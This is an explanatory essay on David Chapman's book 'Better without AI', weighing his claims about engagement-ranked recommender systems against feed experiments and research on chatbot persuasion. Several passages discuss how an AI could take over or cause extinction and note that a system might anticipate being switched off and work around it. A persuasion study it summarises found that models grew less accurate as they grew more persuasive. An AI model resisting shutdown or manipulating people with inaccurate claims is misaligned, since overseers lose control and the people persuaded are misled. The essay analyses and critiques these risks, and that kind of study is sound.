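# David Chapman's "Better without AI": recommender systems, moderate catastrophes and the case against advanced AI

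## What is "Better without AI", and what does it say makes AI dangerous?

*Better without AI* (2023) is a book by David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Chapman argues that AI systems already in wide use damage society, that slightly stronger systems could cause disasters as bad as the worst wars of the past, and that nobody should pursue advanced AI unless someone first finds a specific way for it to end well. His main example of a harmful existing system is the recommender system, which predicts what each user will respond to and chooses what to show them accordingly. The book appeared soon after ChatGPT, a chatbot, brought AI risk into the newspapers. Chapman sided with neither of the two camps that dominated the debate at the time, and his account of what makes an AI dangerous was unusual.

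### The author and the book

Chapman worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, when most researchers expected a machine to act by making a logical plan and then carrying it out. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), he was the first to apply computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, to robot planning. He proved that no feasible general method could let a machine plan for every contingency. His earlier book on AI, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), describes Sonja, a program that uses instructions during visually guided activity. According to *About my sites*, he later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company. He has since written long web books on meaning, the limits of formal rationality, and Buddhism.

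Chapman's record fits poorly with one hostile reader's view that he wrote *Better without AI* out of a grudge because his own technology had lost out to neural networks. Neural networks are the programs behind today's AI, and their behaviour comes from many numerical weights adjusted automatically on data. In 1990 Chapman was proposing that robots should gain physical skill through machine learning. In the Nautilus interview, he said that the logic-based approach of the 1970s and 1980s had definitively failed, while neural networks had some spectacular successes.

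The book appeared free on the web in 2023, and Cloud Pattern Press published a paperback of a little over 200 pages on 29 December that year. It has an introduction and five chapters. "What is the Scary kind of AI?" looks for the property that makes AI dangerous. "Apocalypse now" covers the harm Chapman already sees and the disasters it could grow into. A chapter of practical advice lists seven actions against AI risks, and "Radical progress without Scary AI" discusses whether science and medicine need powerful AI to advance. In "A future we would like", Chapman invites readers to work out what they want from the future before asking what AI could do for it. The criticism of neural networks is in a technical companion, "Gradient Dissent".

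*Better without AI* appears to have a small readership. Someone posted a link and excerpts on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, and a short, mostly friendly discussion followed. On the community weblog MetaFilter, chavenet's post *Moderate apocalypses* drew 21 comments in January 2025, several of them scathing. Matt Arnold read the book and its companion aloud on the podcast *Fluidity*, with Chapman's permission, and finished that same month. On Goodreads, the book has three reviews and ten ratings, which average four stars out of five. The security researcher Bruce Schneier mentioned it briefly in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* in June 2023: "David Chapman is good on scary AI." No journal appears to have reviewed the book, and no named researcher appears to have assessed it at length, so the evidence for and against its claims has to come mostly from people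 who were not writing about Chapman.

### Between AI ethics and AI safety

Chapman places the book in a gap between AI ethics and AI safety. In his account, AI ethics deals with the harms of systems already in use, which are real but limited in scale. AI safety deals with human extinction, usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chapman is concerned with dangers that are larger than those of AI ethics and, he thinks, more likely than those of AI safety. He calls them moderate apocalypses, meaning disasters that are worse than one that kills a few million people but fall short of extinction. The home page of *Better without AI* describes them as reaching "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions".

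Chapman has two reasons for focusing on moderate catastrophes. The first is that he thinks they are more likely than very good or very bad outcomes, though he offers few numbers to support this. A LessWrong reader who basically accepted the premise still doubted that moderate disasters were more likely, and a commenter on chavenet's thread complained that Chapman dismisses the work of thinking through how likely his scenarios are. The second reason is practical, and it holds even if he is wrong about the odds. Chapman grants that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle, but, as Arnold summarises the chapter, "no one has any idea how to prevent them", whereas people can do something about smaller catastrophes.

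This picture of the field is rather coarse. A large part of AI safety is alignment research, which tries to make a system's behaviour match what its operators intend, and that covers present-day failures as well as the end of the world. Some people also held views in between. Schneier, for example, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but explained within days that he did not expect extinction. He thought AI was about as dangerous as the other two, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", which is close to Chapman's own position.

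Chapman's middle position had an advantage in 2023, when the camps were accusing each other of caring about the wrong people. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) criticizes dogmatic believers in the long-term future because they would sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. Chapman is hard to accuse of this, since the people he expects to suffer are mostly alive now.

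### Power without a mind

Stories of AI catastrophe usually involve a future system that is different in kind from today's. In the first chapter, Chapman complains that nobody can explain clearly what the difference would be, and that this confusion draws attention away from existing technology. He considers the differences people usually propose and rejects them.

Chapman sets self-awareness aside early. People have a strong intuition that intelligence needs some special mental ingredient, but no one has a coherent account of what it is or does, so he treats it as lying in the eye of the beholder and mainly irrelevant to risk. He takes agency, the capacity to act on one's own goals, a little more seriously. Many people reject AI risk on the ground that machines cannot have real goals or intentions. Chapman agrees that the notion of agency is nebulous, but argues that the risk remains even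 without "real" agency. Software that shuts down a hospital's power does the same damage whether or not it has real intentions.

Chapman argues that people should fear power rather than intelligence. Writers on AI risk often reason that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so something cleverer than humans would dominate humans. Chapman replies that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, apparently through cultural evolution, and the leap in power since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. He uses "Scary AI" to mean AI that creates large, new, unchecked pools of power, whether people or machines use that power, and he thinks the sensible defence is to guard against specific harms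 from specific, plausible powers.

The history is sound, but it proves less than Chapman needs. It shows that raw intelligence did little for humans until culture started to accumulate, but not what happens once machines that can draw on everything already written start adding to that culture. The contrast with mainstream AI safety is also weaker than the section title "Fear Power, Not Intelligence" suggests. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique to which Chapman refers, lays out the standard argument for existential risk before disputing it. One branch of that argument doesn't require overwhelming intelligence. In it, AI systems gradually come to control the future because they gain power and resources more readily than humans do. The standard argument differs from Chapman's in also requiring the systems to have bad goals.

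Chapman's willingness to explain behavior without a mind goes back to his research. In Brian Marick's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman gives the example of a student household with a stack of mismatched bowls. People take a decent bowl from near the top, wash it and put it back on top. Over time the good bowls all end up at the top, though nobody decided to sort them or has the pattern in mind. Chapman and his colleague Philip Agre used the same principle to build Pengi, a program that played an arcade game where a penguin and a swarm of bees kick ice blocks at each other. A simulated visual system marked whatever mattered at that moment, such as the bee threatening the penguin, and a fixed network of logic gates turned the system's output into the next move. The network had no memory or plan, yet the penguin dodged bees and set traps for them.

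In the book's section on diverse forms of agency, Chapman argues that agency need not be human-like to be dangerous, because some AIs may cause what Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023) summarises as "agent-like harms in inhuman ways".

This matters most for recommender systems. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook scores a typical one, a neural network trained to maximise the time users spend watching videos, on eight dimensions of agency. It scores high on goal-directedness and internal coordination, and fairly well on learning and flexibility. It scores poorly on autonomy, since it acts only when a user turns up, and it has no body and can't reflect on its goals. People recognise an agent mostly by some combination of a body, self-started movement, evident goals and continuity over time. A list of suggested videos shows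 them very little of that, so a user watching for a hostile mind wouldn't be on guard against it. But the recommender does have learning, flexibility and effective pursuit of a goal, which are among the things that make an opponent hard to deal with. Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against their own considered aims, such as health or relationships. His example of the resulting harm is digital addiction.

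Crook agrees with Chapman on the main point, that a system can work against people without resembling a person. But Crook explains the harm using properties of agency, each measured separately, and he thinks no one can understand it without them. If he is right, the rule "power, not minds" is too simple, because an explanation of the harm can leave out self-awareness but must include goal-directedness and learning.

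The distinction hardly matters for insecure computers. Breaking into other people's machines is a key source of power in many stories of AI doom, and according to Arnold's notes, Chapman thinks it is easy because almost no one has a serious incentive to prevent it. Suppose one official fears a scheming superintelligence and another fears a criminal gang with a good hacking tool. Both should want software with fewer security holes. They would disagree only about how to deal with an attacker who gets through, since the police can arrest a gang but not a superintelligence.

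That last difference points to a weakness in the premise. Whether power stays unchecked depends partly on how its holder responds to checks. An owner can switch off a passive system that does harm, provided the owner wants to. But the owner may be unable to switch off a system that can anticipate the attempt and work around it, so even someone who cares only about power has reason to ask whether a system is pursuing something. Chapman has a fair reply for the systems he mostly writes about, whose owners profit from them and don't want to switch them off.

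Readers on MetaFilter questioned why Chapman singles out AI if the danger is unchecked power. One of them, commenting on chavenet's post, objected that he counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and assorted social ills as "AI", and another wondered whether the root evil was simply capitalism. Chapman can answer that his definition covers only new pools of power created by AI, but he then has to show that the software adds something to what the companies would have done anyway.

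### The conditional call to shut AI down

In the introduction, Chapman concludes that AI should be shut down unless someone finds a specific path to a good outcome. He says people who think about AI risk have come up with dozens of plausible bad scenarios but have found no such path.

The "AI" in that sentence excludes narrow systems specialised for particular technical tasks, which Chapman thinks are probably feasible, useful and safe. A convincing good scenario would defeat the introduction's argument, but Chapman drops that condition in the chapter of practical advice. There, according to Arnold's summary, he argues that existing and near-future AIs are net harmful and that people should shut them down instead of hoping to make them safe. A good scenario would not defeat this argument, because it rests on present harm.

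The lack of good scenarios is evidence that AI is dangerous only to the extent that such scenarios would be more likely to exist if AI were safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding no detailed good scenario is 95% if AI is dangerous and 80% if it is safe. Someone who started at even odds should then move only to about 54% for danger. There is reason to think the second figure is high, because the people who write detailed AI scenarios are disproportionately people who worry about AI. Good outcomes are also harder to write down, since a disaster can follow from one failure while a good century consists of countless small adjustments that no one foresees. For example, nobody had a specific path to a good outcome for electricity.

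Chapman himself weakens the contrast, at least for AI that might radically speed up technology. He allows that the result could be extremely good or extremely bad, and that there are currently no good explanations of how either would happen.

A LessWrong commenter rejected the premise, saying that "there are in fact, scenarios where there are good outcomes." The commenter gives three general reasons for doubt: predictions of catastrophe have a poor record, most technologies turn out to matter less than people expected, and the forum attracts people who already believe that AI will arrive soon and change everything. The last reason is the useful one, because it explains how a community could produce dozens of bad scenarios and no good ones whatever the truth about AI. But the commenter doesn't describe a specific path to a good outcome, which is what Chapman demanded.

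The demand is more persuasive as a rule about who owes an explanation. Chapman says that promises of an AI utopia "lack any specific substance", and that people can probably get the hoped-for benefits without the risks. It is reasonable to ask someone who proposes to run a large risk on everybody's behalf how the benefit will come about, and "it will work out somehow" is a poor answer. This rule applies only if the risk is large and the benefits are available some other way, but it doesn't require the claim that silence proves danger.

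## How are recommender systems supposed to damage society, and does the evidence agree?

Chapman thinks the risk is large mainly because of the recommender and advertising systems of the large internet companies, which most of his readers already use. He treats these systems as one thing and calls it Mooglebook. In "Apocalypse now", Chapman (2023) argues that current AI systems could bring on an apocalypse without further technical progress. In the chapter's first section, "At war with the machines", he says that the apocalypse has begun.

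### The mechanism

The first step in the argument is data collection. To predict what someone will respond to, a company needs a record of what that person and many similar people responded to before. According to Arnold's notes, Chapman considers the databases that companies gather through internet surveillance a main resource for harmful AI.

The company then uses the data to predict engagement, meaning measurable responses such as clicks, shares, replies and viewing time. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's ranking algorithm of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such a system treats a response as a sign that the user wants more of the same and fills the feed with the posts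 most likely to get a response.

People then adapt. Someone who gets a thousand shares for insulting the other party and a dozen for explaining a pension reform will probably write more insults, and a party's press office can do the same. This is what Chapman means when he says that the systems recruit people. A recommender directs attention, and people who want that attention write the slogans and run the campaigns, which the recommender can't do itself. Nobody at the company has to ask them to, or even know that it is happening.

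The next step in the argument, from posts to institutions, is the least specific. The reasoning seems to be that a party or newspaper can act only if its members roughly agree on what is happening and what the organisation is for, and that they stop agreeing when attacking colleagues earns more attention than settling disagreements with them. In the book's blurb, Chapman says that AI systems nobody understands already make major social and cultural decisions, which may crush people's ability to make sense of the world and therefore to act in it. He thinks scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions to the point of collapse are "not just likely, but well under way".

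Companies earn advertising revenue by keeping users engaged. Chapman says that most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry, so the profits from today's systems pay for stronger ones. He adds that the companies' primary motive for funding this research may be to improve their public image and offset their obvious harms.

This link in the argument has aged worst. By January 2025, commenters on chavenet's post were discussing Microsoft's backing of OpenAI and a reported $500 billion AI investment involving SoftBank. Investors who expect to sell AI to businesses don't need the revenue from feeds. The image motive was already doubtful for recommender systems, since better predictions bring in more engagement and so more advertising. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on this link, because the feeds would do the same harm if the companies spent the profits on something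 else.

### Artificial ideology

Chapman calls the most dangerous product of this process artificial ideology. Arnold summarizes it as "new viral ideologies, created unintentionally by recommender systems", and Chapman fears these could cause social collapse.

An artificial ideology would develop through selection, without anyone designing it, whereas an ordinary ideology usually has authors who write it down and argue for it. Millions of people post variations on political opinions. The recommender shows the most engaging versions to more people, and others copy and vary those. After enough rounds, this produces a set of opinions that circulate together because they hold attention. They need not follow from one another or benefit the people who believe them.

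The claim that recommenders create ideologies is testable in principle. If it is true, feeds should move people towards combinations of opinion that no party or movement was already promoting. Feeds that only move people towards existing positions are amplifying politics rather than creating ideologies, though that may also be harmful.

### A small advantage, repeated

An invented example, which is not Chapman's, gives an idea of how strong the feedback could be. Suppose that a feed starts with equal shares of calm and angry posts. Calm posts engage 4% of the people who see them and angry posts 5%. In each round, the system gives each kind of post a share of the feed proportional to the engagement it got in the last round. Angry posts then gain on calm ones by a factor of 5/4 every round, and after *n* rounds their share of the feed is

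(5/4)ⁿ / (1 + (5/4)ⁿ)

That is 56% after one round, 75% after five and 90% after ten. Nobody's taste has changed, and at least 95% of viewers still ignore any given post.

On his blog Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow relays a similar account from a data scientist named Leek. A recommender shows the most popular option more often, so people pick it more often, and after a few rounds a varied catalogue "collapses onto one dominant option". Leek's examples include cuisines and types of shop, so the loop isn't specific to anger. It amplifies whatever has an advantage. Chapman's argument therefore also requires that hostility has an advantage. Brady and colleagues, whose theory Milli and colleagues discuss, suggest that it does because people are biased towards learning from prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional material. This bias may once have been useful, but an algorithm that maximises attention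 exploits it.

The example leaves out most of what would slow the loop down. People may get bored with anger. Suppose the engagement rate of angry posts falls by half a percentage point for every ten points of the feed they gain beyond the first fifty. The two engagement rates are then equal once angry posts make up 70% of the feed, and their share levels off there. People also have different tastes, so one user's feed might fill up with angry posts while another's fills up with gardening. Users can leave, and companies can rank posts by other things as well. But the example also assumes a fixed difference in appeal and ignores Chapman's recruits, who would speed the loop up by responding to the first few rounds with more and better angry posts.

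### What the algorithm selects

Milli and colleagues measured the advantage on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set held the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The study needed the second set for comparison because an angry feed might otherwise reflect only the user's choice to follow angry accounts.

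The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread in the ratings. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Users felt worse about the other side by 0.17, and slightly better about their own by 0.08, after reading the political tweets the algorithm picked. They also reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, because they assumed a platform wants its users to come back.

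Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose for them. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what each user said they valued, the resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, though it may also have shown users more that they already agreed with.

This is good evidence that engagement ranking selects for hostility, but the effect doesn't look like the runaway loop in the example. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), so the loop had about seven years to run before the audit. By then the feed was moderately angrier than a chronological one, which is far from a 90% takeover. This comparison may understate the algorithm's effect, though. If the algorithm had led people to post more angrily over those years, both sets of tweets would be angrier,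 and the difference between them would not show it.

### Whether feeds change their readers

A hostile feed matters more if it changes the people who read it. In the best-known experiment on this, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the users saw substantially different political content and spent less effort on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. One worry about such a partnership is that the company controls the algorithm being tested. If it adjusts the algorithm to calm things down during a tense election, the experiment compares a chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked one.

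A later experiment avoided this problem by working independently of the platform. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) had participants install a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X (formerly Twitter) for a week. Some saw more posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw fewer. This altered affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Because the researchers changed only the ranking, this is the most direct support for Chapman's view that the selection of posts matters. But they also decided which posts to move, so the result shows what a ranking could do and leaves open what X's own ranking does.

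Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking algorithm in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. Roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

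Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain part of this asymmetry by the fact that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off.

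This makes the earlier result from Meta less reassuring than it looked. If a feed influences people early on and has a lasting effect on which accounts they follow, turning it off years later will appear to do nothing. The effects are modest, though. The estimate for switching the algorithmic feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, as only a minority of users do, and several of the results are barely statistically significant.

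The experiment's results on affective polarisation went against Chapman. Neither switch had a significant effect, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. This is compatible with what Milli and colleagues found, since they asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, and the irritation people reported may fade within hours.

The experiment also provides little evidence of artificial ideology. People who switched to the ranked feed gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime, which were already Republican priorities, so X was amplifying an existing party's positions. However, the survey was not designed to detect a new ideology, and its fixed questions about familiar issues could easily have missed one.

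Chapman treats the companies as a single Mooglebook, which is a problem here because the findings differ between platforms. X's ranking changed people's opinions, while the experiment on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with. They suggest that platforms may differ because their owners have different objectives. If that is right, the harm depends a good deal on each company's choices.

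### From attitudes to institutions

All these experiments measure individuals over a few months at most, so they don't directly test Chapman's larger claim that organisations slowly stop working. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the seven-week experiment on X, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. That is plausible, but any null result could be explained the same way, so it is only a reason not to dismiss Chapman's claim yet.

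A longer experiment of the same kind would still miss most of the damage Chapman describes. People given a chronological feed still live among people who have kept the ranked one. They read posts written for the algorithm and vote for parties that campaign with it in mind. If he is right, the damage reaches both groups about equally, and the difference between them is near zero. The null results therefore count against the idea that feeds make their readers hate the other side, but they are very weak evidence on whether feeds change how politicians and editors behave.

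Researchers would have to compare whole places or organisations to find that out. If a platform introduced a ranking algorithm in some countries before others, researchers could check whether parties became more hostile in the countries that got it first. They could also follow the same politicians before and after a platform changes its formula to see whether their posts change to suit it. This would directly test the claim about recruitment, which is probably the easiest part of the chain to test.

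The decay of institutions is harder to study, because almost any bad news can seem to confirm it. Researchers would need to choose their measures in advance, such as how often parties split or whether legislatures pass their budgets on time. If the decline began well before recommender systems, or went just as fast where few people use them, Chapman would be largely wrong about the cause.

The evidence closest to institutions comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm demotes posts by traditional media, so newspapers lose part of their audience. That is a real effect on an institution, but it is far from collapse. Chapman's claim that collapse is "well under way" is at present a conjecture, with a plausible mechanism and good evidence for the early steps of that mechanism.

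### Life online, free choice and capitalism

The most pointed criticism of this part of the book comes from a commenter on chavenet's post who found much of the book convincing until it reached artificial ideologies, a subject the commenter knew better. One complaint was that the idea of recommenders fomenting an apocalypse depends on "an overly-online view of human behavior". Gauthier and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that a quarter of American adults name social media as their main source of news and only half get news there even sometimes. The experiments can't show whether the complaint is right, because they recruited only people who used the platforms. Chapman's best reply is that recommenders can also influence people who aren't online. If candidates and journalists spend their days on these platforms, the effects can reach voters who never use them, since those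 voters still choose among the candidates and read the journalists.

The same commenter said that Chapman's views on ideology and politics treat human behaviour as determined, in a way that history doesn't support. Chapman invites the charge when he writes that "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences are controlling our brains". Research on YouTube is a reason to be cautious about such language. Milli and colleagues point out that studies found users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. Chapman would lose little by dropping the talk of controlled brains, because the mechanism doesn't require control. In the invented example, one extra response per hundred viewers was enough to transform the feed, and each viewer remained free to ignore it.

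The commenter also thought that Chapman "wildly underestimates how adaptable humans are". People do adapt. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed before anyone paid them to. Chapman also allows for a reaction, but the one he describes in the blurb is a revolt against the machines that destroys systems people need to survive. A better reply to the commenter is that individual adaptation may come too late or change too little. Switching off X's algorithm did not reverse the shift in opinion, and a person who cleans up their own feed does not change what wins attention for a politician. This reply is weaker against collective adaptation, such as new rules or new habits among journalists, and Chapman gives little reason to expect those to fail.

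Critics also suspect that Chapman blames AI for what advertising or capitalism does. The commenter quoted above was especially scornful of the claim that artificial ideologies had made capitalism irrelevant. The critics have a point, because the business model explains why companies rank by engagement at all. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised experiments, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. A company that sells advertising has good reason to want that.

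But the business model doesn't determine what the software does. Milli and colleagues compared different ways of choosing tweets for the same users, on the same platform with the same owner, and the level of hostility changed with the ranking. The software therefore has an effect of its own, which a complaint about capitalism would miss. We can't tell from their audit whether a company that depends on advertising would accept a calmer feed if people spent less time on it.

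## What disasters does Chapman expect, and why not the usual story of extinction?

If institutions collapse, Chapman expects the result to resemble the worst of the twentieth century. In "Apocalypse now", he explores one way AI could cause human extinction in the near term, then sketches several disaster scenarios. He thinks AI might conceivably kill everyone by shattering societies and cultures, but that dictatorships, genocides and world wars are more likely.

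Readers seem to find the scenarios hard to retell. When a commenter on chavenet's post asked for examples of moderate apocalypses, nobody described one, and the only list anyone posted covered the actions the book recommends.

### From text generators to world war

The introduction describes the slowest of the disasters. In this scenario, once AI makes the critical decisions, governments take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, companies stop understanding their own strategies, university courses turn bizarre, and once-respected sources publish "mysteriously persuasive nonsense". Chapman thinks ordinary people may sink into helplessness.

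A more violent scenario involves text generators, Chapman's term for programs such as ChatGPT. As one LessWrong reviewer describes it, companies tune text generators for engagement, the output provokes people into political activism, and the activism leads to world war. The reviewer considers this a mild extrapolation of what AI could already do in 2023. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among posts people have already written, a text generator can produce a thousand versions of a slogan and keep whichever gets the most response.

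The last step is the weakest, because most protest movements, even very large ones, don't start wars. Something must also stop governments from calming things down. One possibility, suggested in the introduction, is that leaders who no longer understand their own government's actions would be bad at backing out of a crisis. But then the war depends on two things going wrong together.

Chapman adds that it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilisation. This is in tension with his practical reason for studying moderate disasters, which was that people can still do something about them. He doesn't contradict himself, because he says only that it may be too late, but the more seriously he means the warning, the weaker that reason becomes.

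### A deliberately absurd scenario

Another LessWrong reader wanted to dismiss the second detailed scenario as absurd, then read in the next part of the book that the absurdity was deliberate. The point seems to be that a real disaster doesn't have to make sense as a story. If software promotes whatever gets a response, nobody checks whether the resulting movement has coherent aims, and people can fight just as hard over incoherent ones.

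In the same part of the book, Chapman refers to "Sort By Controversial", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander about software that learns to write maximally divisive statements. If the statements are divisive enough, publishing them causes harm even if the software has no plan or hostile intent.

History gives some reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is absurd. In the spring of 1914, a story in which an archduke's murder led to a general European war within about five weeks would have sounded contrived. But most contrived stories never come true, and making a scenario absurd on purpose also makes it hard to criticise. The complaint that Chapman neglects likelihoods is fair here.

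The scenarios are easier to defend as rehearsals. Chapman recommends imagining potential harms in as much detail as possible, and even an unlikely scenario can expose a weakness that matters in more likely ones. For example, even if the crisis never happens, a government learns something useful by asking how it would calm one while its citizens are reading machine-written propaganda.

### The leaps in the extinction story

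The usual extinction story starts with a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves its own design, each new version is better at making improvements, and the AI soon far surpasses any human. It then makes new scientific discoveries, invents a weapon such as swarms of microscopic machines, and kills everyone before anyone can react.

According to the first LessWrong reviewer, Chapman grants that nobody could stop the usual extinction scenario if it began. He doubts that it would begin, because it depends on a chain of leaps: extremely fast self-improvement, solving physics in seconds, and then nanomachines.

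The extinction story includes the invented technology because an AI needs electricity and computer chips, which people supply. An AI that killed everyone with an ordinary weapon would soon stop running unless it could replace human industry quickly, without the mines, factories and slow experiments that industry has always required. The argument would be hard to make without this step, which is the one Chapman doubts.

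Defenders of the extinction argument usually reply that nanomachines are only an example, and that a superintelligence could use some other technology. This makes only the third leap more likely. As a made-up example, if each of the three leaps has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If there are instead four possible technologies, each with an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 15/16, and the total rises to about 23%. Adding more technologies can't raise the total above 25%, because the first two leaps must still happen. But even a 12.5% risk of extinction would be appalling, so Chapman's doubts alone don't justify complacency.

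The LessWrong reviewer tried the substitution and was not convinced. The best replacement they had heard of was an AI that designs an extremely dangerous virus, which might cause mass suffering but probably wouldn't kill everyone. This supports Chapman's argument, since such a plague would be a moderate apocalypse.

Defenders also dispute the first leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED* is a rebuttal to Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence would cause extinction. Collier had called an intelligence explosion "a key plank of the MIRI story" and said that slower progress would give people more than one attempt at making AI safe. If the rebuttal is right that the danger doesn't depend on an explosion, the extinction story needs one fewer leap than Chapman claims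 and becomes more likely. If Collier is right, smaller disasters would probably come first and serve as warnings, which fits Chapman's focus on such disasters.

Chapman questions particular steps in the usual extinction story without dismissing AI risk in general, and he still concludes that people should act. He considers it futile to ask when "it" will happen, because nobody has a coherent description of what "it" is. But as Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023) summarises his view, an AI apocalypse is possible, "so we should try to avert it." Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) instead looks for a social pattern behind fears that technology will destroy civilisation. It points out that people have long expected this and that it hasn't happened, but allows that each prediction deserves its own evaluation.

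The record of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to report a correct prediction of extinction. The record is more informative about smaller catastrophes, but less comforting, since states used industrial technology to kill tens of millions of people in two world wars.

Chapman's doubts about the extinction story don't put him on the side of AI developers. An optimistic developer may find the same leaps implausible and conclude that work should continue, whereas Chapman concludes that people should look harder at the harm today's products could do. One commenter on chavenet's post hoped that the book wasn't "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that its developers deserve more money to control it. The war scenario would do little to promote AI, because the product that starts the war is designed to keep people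 on a website.

### Is alignment theory too abstract?

The same LessWrong reviewer shared Chapman's doubts about nanomachines but thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss theoretical work on alignment as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. The reviewer suspected that this dismissal helps win over readers who distrust long deductive arguments, and disliked it as a strategic distortion of the facts.

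Chapman's more specific complaint is that speculation about autonomous AI relies on simplistic theories of motivation and confuses them with theories of ethics. He says that systems built on these ideas would be monsters. If he is right about a given theory, that is a serious fault.

But the reviewer is right about the general charge. A central worry in alignment theory is that a system will optimize a measurable stand-in for what people want and produce results they don't want. This abstract idea describes Chapman's main example well. Twitter's algorithm predicted engagement, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. In the notes to "At war with the machines", Chapman even recommends an interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell as an introduction to research on "recommender alignment", which he treats as analogous to AI alignment. Chapman can reasonably say that alignment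 theorists chose the wrong examples, but it is harder for him to say that their theory is irrelevant.

### Can chatbots move people's politics?

The war scenario depends on text generators being able to change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each persuasive conversation, the model was instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

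The chatbots were fairly persuasive. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

One part of the research comes close to the mechanism Chapman fears. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. The second model was thus a recommender, choosing among replies that a machine had just written. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of openly available models. A small one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from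 about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Size mattered less. Multiplying the computing power used to train a model by ten added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. This is mixed news for Chapman, because the largest companies don't automatically get a monopoly on persuasion, but a cheap method that works on small models is hard for anyone to stop.

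The results also bear on the "mysteriously persuasive nonsense" in Chapman's introduction. The persuasion was not very mysterious, since models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point, and some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in different moral terms, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade. Chapman was closer to the truth about the nonsense. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

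The experiments recorded participants' opinions but not whether they later joined a protest, so they don't show that chatbots can lead people to activism, let alone war. The researchers also trained the models to produce agreement, whereas in Chapman's scenario companies train them to produce engagement, and an argument that persuades someone may not move them to act. Since the positions were politically balanced, the experiments can't show whether chatbots would polarize a whole population. The seven-week experiment on X is a reason for caution about assuming they would, because it changed opinions on policy but had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

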